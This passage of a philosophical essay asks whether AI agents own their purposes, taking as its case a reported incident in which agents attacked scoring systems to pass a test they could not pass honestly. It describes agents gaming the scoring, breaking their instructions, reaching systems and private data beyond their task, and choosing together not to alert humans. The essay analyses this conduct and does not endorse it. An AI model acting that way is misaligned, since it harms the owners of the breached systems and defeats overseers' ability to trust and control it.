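Fourie agrees that an AI system's ends come from outside, through its design, training and use, but he also explains why it can appear to develop ambitions. He uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what must be true if an end is to be achieved. In Aristotle's example, a saw must be made of iron if it is to cut wood. Similarly, if an agent is to pass a test it cannot pass honestly, it must know how the scoring works, so it will look for that information without needing a purpose of its own. Fourie adds that people can impose conflicting ends at different levels. In July, the instructions ruled out shortcuts, but the training had perhaps rewarded them.

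This explains the attack quite well, but it is less clear that an end which comes from outside must stay external. Natural selection gave cats their hunger, and parents give children many of their ambitions, yet we still count these as the cat's and the child's own. An Aristotelian can reply that cats and children are living things, whose natures develop from within. The argument then depends on self-maintenance, or on something else that living things have and machines lack.

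### Desires in a file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach the opposite conclusion by applying philosophers' existing theories of desire. Their main example is an agent in a simulated town called Smallville. Researchers gave the agent a written description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The surrounding program stored this description in a file with the agent's observations, and supplied the relevant parts to a language model whenever the agent made plans. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

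On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party-planning agent has desires on this theory. It also has them on Dennett's, because its many conversations are hard to explain unless it wants the party to happen. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so the agent has no desires if it cannot feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of desire do not require consciousness, and they think someone could act from duty without feeling any pleasure.

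The party planner's desire still seems thin, because the researchers could replace one sentence in the file and the agent would presumably drop the party without regret. The hunger striker's wish might be editable too, so the difference is probably that hers is connected to her friendships, her politics and her memories of the prisoner. If surgeons removed only the wish, the rest of her mind would give her reasons to form it again. By this standard, the July agents' pursuit of a pass was more their own than the planner's desire for a party was. They persisted even though their written instructions ruled out the means they were using, so changing a sentence might not have been enough to stop them.

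### Whether a fixed model can change

Simone Weil thought that using force changes whoever uses it. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, which suggests that an agent's actions couldn't change it in this way, but the answer depends on whether we consider the agent's context, its memory or its retraining.

The *context* is the text the model takes in at each step, including what the agent has already done in the current run. The July agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have. They expected the scorer to find that moment in their records, and some became more willing to take risks for the others. Their earlier actions affected how they made later choices. A critic may object that the model followed the same rule throughout and only its input changed, but the commander who stopped thinking about his orders also followed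 a fixed rule.

*Memory*, in the form of stored notes, can carry a change beyond one run. The agent that set up the main message board gave its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer built on them. When an interruption returned an agent to an earlier state, its messages to the others remained. An agent that relies on such records is almost the opposite of Henry Molaison, an American who could form hardly any new memories after brain surgery in 1953. Molaison got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. The agent has a record of what it did but is no more skilled than before, except to the extent that reading the record helps.

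Only *retraining* changes the model itself. A model trained by reward learns from its own behaviour, so one that often earns reward by cheating becomes more likely to cheat. This is close to what Weil described, but developers decide when it happens. The change also affects every later run, including runs that had no part in the cheating, whereas a person who commits violence is the one hardened by it. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the attack, so what those agents did will probably never change it.

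A language-model agent can therefore change through what it does, though the lasting changes happen at other times and through people's decisions. Weil's claim about force distinguishes people less sharply from such an agent than from a torpedo.

### Learning to be an agent

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) thinks that agency takes much longer to acquire than AI companies suppose, about twenty years in humans. At four or five, children grasp that other people have thoughts and wishes, and they begin to remember events and imagine future ones. They learn to make complex plans only in adolescence, and they learn much of this from their mistakes with other people. Mumford would therefore start an office agent as an apprentice that gets to know its colleagues. He describes an AI that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine. An employee asked it for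 a tungsten cube as a joke, and it bought a stock of cubes that nobody wanted.

Mumford thinks all natural life has a drive for power over its surroundings and a drive to nurture its offspring, while AI agents have power but no understanding of nurturing. The July agents do not quite fit this description. They divided up work, apologised for false alarms and took risks for agents they called their peers, which looks much like the cooperative play that Mumford treats as a milestone. But they did not extend this cooperation to people. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Mumford could reply that the agents' peers were mostly copies of themselves with similar problems, so working with them took little understanding of others.

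Even if Mumford is right that children become agents through twenty years among other people, his account explains only what causes agency in humans. It does not rule out other ways of becoming an agent.

In an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale distinguishes capacities that people conflate under the word "soul". *Wisdom* is the ability to use one's intelligence well, which includes seeing a problem in a new way. *Creativity* is the ability to invent rules, and *autonomy* is the ability to question one's own motives. He remarks that AlphaZero, a program that could beat the best human chess players, would never think of bribing a judge. The July agents did something similar, which nobody wanted, when they treated the scoring as part of the problem. By Wolfendale's standard, this was a kind of wisdom.

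The agents showed much less autonomy. One admitted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack because it was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because this would be manipulating a person. These agents let one consideration override another, which is part of what Wolfendale means by autonomy. He also requires that a person be able to ask which goals to have and revise them when they conflict. The records of the attack contain little evidence that the agents asked whether passing the test was worth the trouble.

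### Three uses of "agent"

People use the word "agent" to predict what a system will do, to hold someone responsible for what it did, and to say that the system itself matters morally. Each use has different requirements.

People can predict a system's behavior from its purpose even if that purpose is not its own, as they can with a torpedo. Hugging Face could have used the agents' interest in the scoring to guess where they would look next, whether the purpose belonged to the agents or to someone else.

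Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an agent built to learn from reward could be morally responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Holding an agent responsible requires more than predicting what it will do, but the agent's purpose can come from someone else. A hired killer gets his purpose from a client, and we blame him because he took it on when he could have seen good reason to refuse. Responsibility depends on whether an agent can accept or reject a purpose for reasons, which is close to what Wolfendale means by autonomy.

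Someone can be answerable for a system that lacks this ability. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) assigns responsibility for an agent's conduct to the person or organisation whose authority it acts under. If there is no such party, the agent's owner is responsible, wherever its goals came from. This lets us hold OpenAI responsible for the attack without deciding whose purpose the agents were pursuing, just as we can hold a man responsible for what his dog does.

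Moral status depends on whether things can go well or badly *for* the system. Some philosophers hold that it is good for a being to get what it wants. If so, an agent with real desires matters even if somebody else wrote those desires. But having a purpose of its own may not be enough to give a system moral status. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that growing is in some sense good for a plant, but they do not think this gives plants wellbeing. A purpose may not be necessary either, since a creature that could suffer would matter even if it had no aims. The July records do not show whether the agents could suffer. Their talk of sacrifice is weak evidence that they could, because a language model learns such talk from people.

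It is easy to move from describing an agent's refusal to praising the agent for it. In a comment on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of the agent that refused to join an attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". The record shows that the agent refused and what reason it gave. To deserve praise, it must also have refused because it could recognise a good reason. Hundreds of runs of the same model joined the attack, so chance may have played a large part in the refusal.

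### Danger without ownership

Some critics who deny that there could be a theory of agents are also not very worried about machines that act more and more independently. They expect tools to become more autonomous, but see no reason to think that this will lead to the kind of autonomy people have. This is not reassuring, because the July agents got hold of private records and software although nobody had shown that they were autonomous in the human sense. They were dangerous because they were persistent, found their own means and disregarded their instructions, and a system can do all of that without a purpose of its own.

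The attack does not refute the critics' claim, however, because that claim was about what agency is. They can hold that the July agents were as unlike human agents as a guided missile is and still want better security.

Learning that all the agents' purposes came from people would not have been reassuring either. The agents violated their instructions, so changing those instructions might not have controlled them even if people had assigned all their purposes. To prevent another attack, engineers need to find out what the training rewarded, and they can investigate that without settling whether the resulting purpose belongs to the agents.
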